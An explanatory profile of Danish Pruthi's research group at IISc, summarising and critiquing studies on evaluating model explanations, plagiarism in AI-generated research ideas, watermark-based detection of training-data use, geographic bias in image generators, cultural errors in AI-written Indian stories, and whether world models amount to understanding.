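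### Can a model stand in for a person?

Hiding the explanations during the test protects the teacher-student score from some kinds of cheating, but it doesn't ensure that high-scoring explanations help people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, noting that Pruthi's automated test was not built to mirror a study with people and that its results differed from those of his human study. Attention scored highest of seven methods with model students, but crowdworkers who saw it did no better than those who saw random highlights.

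Chen and colleagues proposed training a model, which they call an agent, on the same task and information that a human participant would get. In one task, the agent had to predict whether increasing one input would increase a model's output. After training on 1,000 examples, it was right 99.7% of the time with LIME and no more than 65% of the time with SHAP, a third method or no explanation. Human participants also did best with LIME, averaging 69.4%, compared with between 41% and 49% in the other conditions. The agents' results also identified the more useful explanations in two other tasks.

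Pruthi and his co-authors have a good answer to part of this. Their human study was too small to support or contradict the automated ranking, and they had described human experiments as a valuable complement to automated ones. Chen's agents also see the explanation during the test, while Pruthi's students do not. When the task was to predict a model's output, an agent with LIME reached 100% after 100 examples, possibly because LIME's weights revealed the output. Showing the explanation during the test makes sense if people will also have it when they make decisions, but then a high score doesn't show that anyone has learned how the model works.

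This answer leaves the main question open. Pruthi's team allowed only explanations that people can read, which matters mostly because people are the intended users, so the score still has to be checked against evidence from people. The hotel study offers a little of that evidence. Integrated gradients did better than LIME with model students, and it also helped people more while they could see the highlights. Neither method helped people when the highlights were hidden, which is the condition used in the teacher-student test.

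Hong and Roth found that, on the same kind of task, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The judges could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, a developer who relied on the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped users.

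Chen and colleagues also keep a role for human studies. They recommend using agents to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. They warn that an agent's accuracy does not predict a person's, and that small differences between explanations may not carry over to people. Researchers still use automated students more broadly. Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), cites Pruthi's test as a precedent for using an automated agent as a proxy for human understanding. But the thesis also treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that no single metric can cover, and it combines automated benchmarks with a study of people checking facts.

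## What does Pruthi's group at IISc study, and what has it found?

On his CV, Pruthi lists three aims for his group at IISc: to detect AI-generated content and curb unhealthy reliance on AI, to measure and improve how AI represents countries and cultures, and to evaluate language models so that people can use them responsibly. The critique of explanation benchmarks that he wrote with Hsia, also while at IISc, fits the third aim.

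In the studies below, Tarun Gupta led the work on AI-written research and on understanding, Kirti Bhagat the work on stories, Saksham Rastogi the work on training data and Abhipsa Basu the work on images. All four lead authors gave IISc as their affiliation. In spring 2026 Pruthi was recruiting PhD and research master's students. He has taught two courses at IISc, Introduction to NLP and Ethics in AI.

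The largest grant that Pruthi lists as sole principal investigator is a $196,350 AI2050 fellowship from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. He was one of 19 researchers in the programme's second cohort and the only one from India, according to IISc's *Danish Pruthi (CDS) selected as AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. As examples of the project's goal, Schmidt Sciences says a model should draw houses in India as realistically as houses in the United States, and answer questions about Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a former Indian prime minister, as accurately as questions about Barack Obama. Pruthi also lists $50,000 from Adobe, two million rupees from Microsoft Research, and three grants totalling $125,000 from Google, whose models his group tests.

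### Research written by AI

By 2024 several teams had reported that language models could produce novel research ideas. They usually asked experts to rate the ideas for novelty and feasibility, but an expert who doesn't know a paper will rate a disguised copy of it as novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work resembling each of 50 AI-written research documents.

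Some of the documents came from The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that writes whole papers. The rest came from a method that Chenglei Si and colleagues had developed at Stanford for generating research proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi counted a document as plagiarized if its method matched an existing one part for part under new wording, or if it borrowed a significant share of its method from earlier work. The experts flagged 18 documents (36%) as plagiarized. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers then checked the claims, and Gupta and Pruthi treat 12 (24%) as verified. Most of the rest also resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a small fraction seemed completely new. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

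The plagiarized documents had passed the automatic checks built into the systems that wrote them, and Gupta and Pruthi found in controlled experiments that separate plagiarism detectors were also inadequate. Software that compares wording finds few matches when a model has renamed every part of a method.

The 24% could be too high or too low. The experts were looking for overlap, which may have made them quick to see it, and the authors who checked their claims had some interest in being credited. But the experts may also have missed some sources. If the 50 documents were a random sample, chance alone would allow a true rate between about 14% and 37%. The figure also doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do, since that would require an equally determined search through human proposals.

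Whether "plagiarism" is the right word is also debatable. A model may reproduce a method from its training data or arrive at the same method independently, and the finished document doesn't show which. The original author gets no credit either way. A commentary by researchers at Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health, described in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), places the responsibility on the scientists who use the tools. That is a demanding responsibility if the tool names no source, because the scientist would have to repeat the experts' search. The search also costs far more than generating the paper, which can cost as little as $15 with The AI Scientist, according to Sachs (2026) in *AI researchers are coming*.

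The study covers systems from 2024, so its percentage may not hold for current ones. Sachs reports that a fully automated AI researcher has since produced a paper that meets scientific standards. This is clear progress in quality, but a competent paper can still reuse someone's idea without credit. Only a new search of the same kind could show whether the rate has changed.

Pruthi has since studied peer review. The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre lists a 2026 paper he wrote with Rounak Saha, Gurusha Juneja and others about conference policies that let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model. Its title states the conclusion that these policies "Are Currently Not Enforceable".

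Another kind of unacknowledged use happens earlier, when a developer trains a model on someone's text. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, offer owners a way to prove it. The owner has a language model rephrase each document several times, and each version carries a different watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others secret. For document i, the test then computes

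dᵢ = PPL(public version) − average PPL(private versions)

PPL, or perplexity, measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The differences should average about zero if the model was not trained on the public version, and less than zero if it was. Rastogi and colleagues added four sets of test questions to a small model's training data, with each set making up less than 0.001% of the data. Their test detected all four (p < 0.001) and gave no false alarms in their checks. The test can't be used for text that is already online, because the owner must prepare the versions before publishing. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to words, which a company may not disclose.

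### Images of ordinary things

Pruthi's work on geographical representation starts from a criticism of how companies market AI. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says that they often sell it as "technology for all of humanity" and contrasts this with the community he lives in. As an example, the profile says that a simple drawing of a house with a triangular roof may look like home to someone from a North American suburb, but not to someone from Mumbai.

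In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) surveyed 540 people in 27 countries. They chose ten common nouns, including house, wedding, kitchen and road, and generated pictures of each with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Half the prompts named the participant's country, and the rest named no country. Each participant rated, from 1 to 5, how well 80 pictures reflected the houses, weddings and so on in their own surroundings. The researchers used four trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes presented as apples, to identify people who weren't paying attention.

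Without a country name, the average score was 2.39. Only the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) scored above 3, while Greece and Japan scored lowest, at about 1.95. Naming the country raised the average to 3.49. Scores rose by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

The second result is the more serious criticism of the models. When the prompt names no country, even an unbiased generator would get low scores from many people, because a single picture of "a house" can't look local in both Athens and Tokyo. That explanation doesn't apply when a user asks for a typical house in Greece, yet 14 of the 27 countries scored only between 3 and 3.5 when the prompt named the country.

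Pruthi told the news site Rest of World that image generators are "purely associative machines", a remark quoted in FlowingData's *National identity stereotypes through generative AI* (2024). A system trained mostly on pictures of footballs on green fields will draw footballs on grass. The scores partly fit this account because they rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64), and populous countries probably supply more training pictures.

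The scores did not correlate with income per head (−0.03), but this sample was very unlikely to reveal a correlation. Basu and colleagues approached residents of 88 countries and got enough answers from 27, of which 15 are in Europe and only one, South Africa, is in Africa. They suspected that including more developing countries might change the result. A later study of text by Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi found that models' stories about richer countries tended to be more distinctive than those about poorer ones.

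Basu and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with software. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and separately tried to predict ratings of Stable Diffusion from ratings of DALL·E 2. Neither method was accurate enough. Pruthi's work on explanations has a similar problem, because measurements made with automated students still need to be checked against people. *GeoDiv* (2026) later introduced a framework for measuring a related quality, the geographical diversity of generated images. Diversity is a separate concern because a generator could draw the same plausible Indian house every time.

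### Stories set in India

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people across India to mark the mistakes in stories set where they live. This addressed two problems, that a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show what is wrong with a picture and that an average for India hides the differences within it. The study appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers.

To list what can go wrong, the team first recruited 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine for group discussions and 15 for individual surveys. Each read at least three English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life, set in their own part of the country. The researchers sorted the participants' objections into seven types.

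| Type of error | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears the mundavalya, an ornament for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a single wedding |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee, "a staple in every South Indian household", wakes a character |
| Oversimplification | The floor art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli", not the local alpana |
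| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into a desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is none |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title "Phuphaji", which belongs to an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

Next, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories set in a place they knew well. Six models wrote the stories, in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators marked 2,925 errors in the 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one.

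The 88% figure includes spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as cultural errors. Only one person read each story, and that person was told to look for errors. Readers would probably also find errors in a human author's story about an unfamiliar district. The comparisons between languages, places and models are more informative, because the same procedure applied to all of them.

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than stories in English. Stories in the nine languages with less text available for training, such as Telugu and Odia, had about four times as many errors as those in English. Most of the increase came from bad spelling, grammar and word choice. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages, apparently because those stories mentioned fewer culturally specific things. Stories set in towns and villages of under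 100,000 people typically had one more error than those set in cities of over a million.

A model can also avoid errors by being vague. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story (3.5), but it also mentioned the fewest foods, customs and other cultural items (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro made 3.9 errors while mentioning 87 items, and it got only 4.5% of them wrong, compared with 8.6% for Llama. Aya, which its developers designed to be multicultural, made the most errors, at 7.8 per story. Gemini is a Google model and one of the authors works at Google DeepMind, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful. Outside annotators, not the authors, marked the errors, which helps.

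To test whether the models make these mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions. For example, one story had placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground, so a question asked where in Manipur the statue stands. On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. On English questions drawn from their own mistakes, they still scored between 71% and 87%. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the knowledge but fail to apply it when generating text.

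The evidence for this is good in English, with some reservations. About 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true/false, so guessing raised the scores. A question can also contain a hint that is missing when a model writes a story. For example, asking which of three dishes people don't usually serve at a wedding reveals that one of them is out of place. The evidence is weaker in Indian languages, where the models got four in ten questions wrong. Aya answered only 36.5% of the Indian-language questions based on its own errors correctly, so many of those errors probably came from a lack of knowledge.

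### Predicting and understanding

Some models know a fact but can't use it in a story, which raises the question of what it would take for a model to understand something. One popular answer is a world model, which *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The best-known evidence that neural networks form world models comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, then found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued from this result that language models understand the world to some extent.

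Gupta and Pruthi argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, and that it is the wrong test of whether AI systems understand. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They use three examples from philosophy, the clearest of which is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes.

The dominoes spring back up after they fall, so signals can travel repeatedly through branching and looping chains. The chains test whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first. If the chains find a divisor, a signal runs down one stretch of dominoes, and if they find none, it runs down another. Because 641 is prime, the dominoes in the "divisor" stretch never fall.

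An observer who tracks every domino can explain why one never fell by saying that its neighbours never fell, and can repeat that answer back along the chain. Each step is correct, but the observer has missed the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that no amount of tracking dominoes would supply it.

They anticipate the obvious reply that the world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states, and they answer that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If a state can be anything, including a mathematical property or the purpose of a machine, defenders can respond to every failure of understanding by adding another state. The defenders would then be building into the states the understanding they claim to explain.

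This answer works against a theory that allows any state at all, but not against a specific claim about a specific network. Researchers could look for a representation of primality inside a model that predicts the dominoes, much as they looked for the Othello board, and alter it to see whether the predictions change. If they found nothing, the claim would be false. Primality also isn't an arbitrary addition, because it helps with prediction. Anyone who knows what the machine does can tell at once that 642 dominoes will set off the divisor stretch, since 642 is even. A narrower version of the argument is still useful. Evidence that a model tracks some states doesn't show that it tracks the ones that explain what is happening.

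Their example from physics is harder to answer this way. To explain why atoms emit light only at specific frequencies, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. A model could predict all of those frequencies without representing why Bohr needed the idea, and adding that history would not improve its predictions. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that someone who doesn't know the problem a theory was meant to solve hasn't understood the theory. Many physics students would disagree, and Gupta and Pruthi accept that other accounts of understanding may suit world models better.

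The dispute depends partly on definitions that researchers have not settled. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models meant for understanding from those meant for prediction, and argues that for the physical world, understanding should come first. It says that models meant for understanding expose the "entities, relations, and mechanisms" needed to interpret a situation. By that definition, a good world model of the domino computer would have to include the machine's purpose, a requirement Gupta and Pruthi call circular.

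Their argument also applies to the teacher-student test in Pruthi's earlier work. A student could predict all of the teacher's answers while knowing no more about the reasons for them than the person watching the dominoes.
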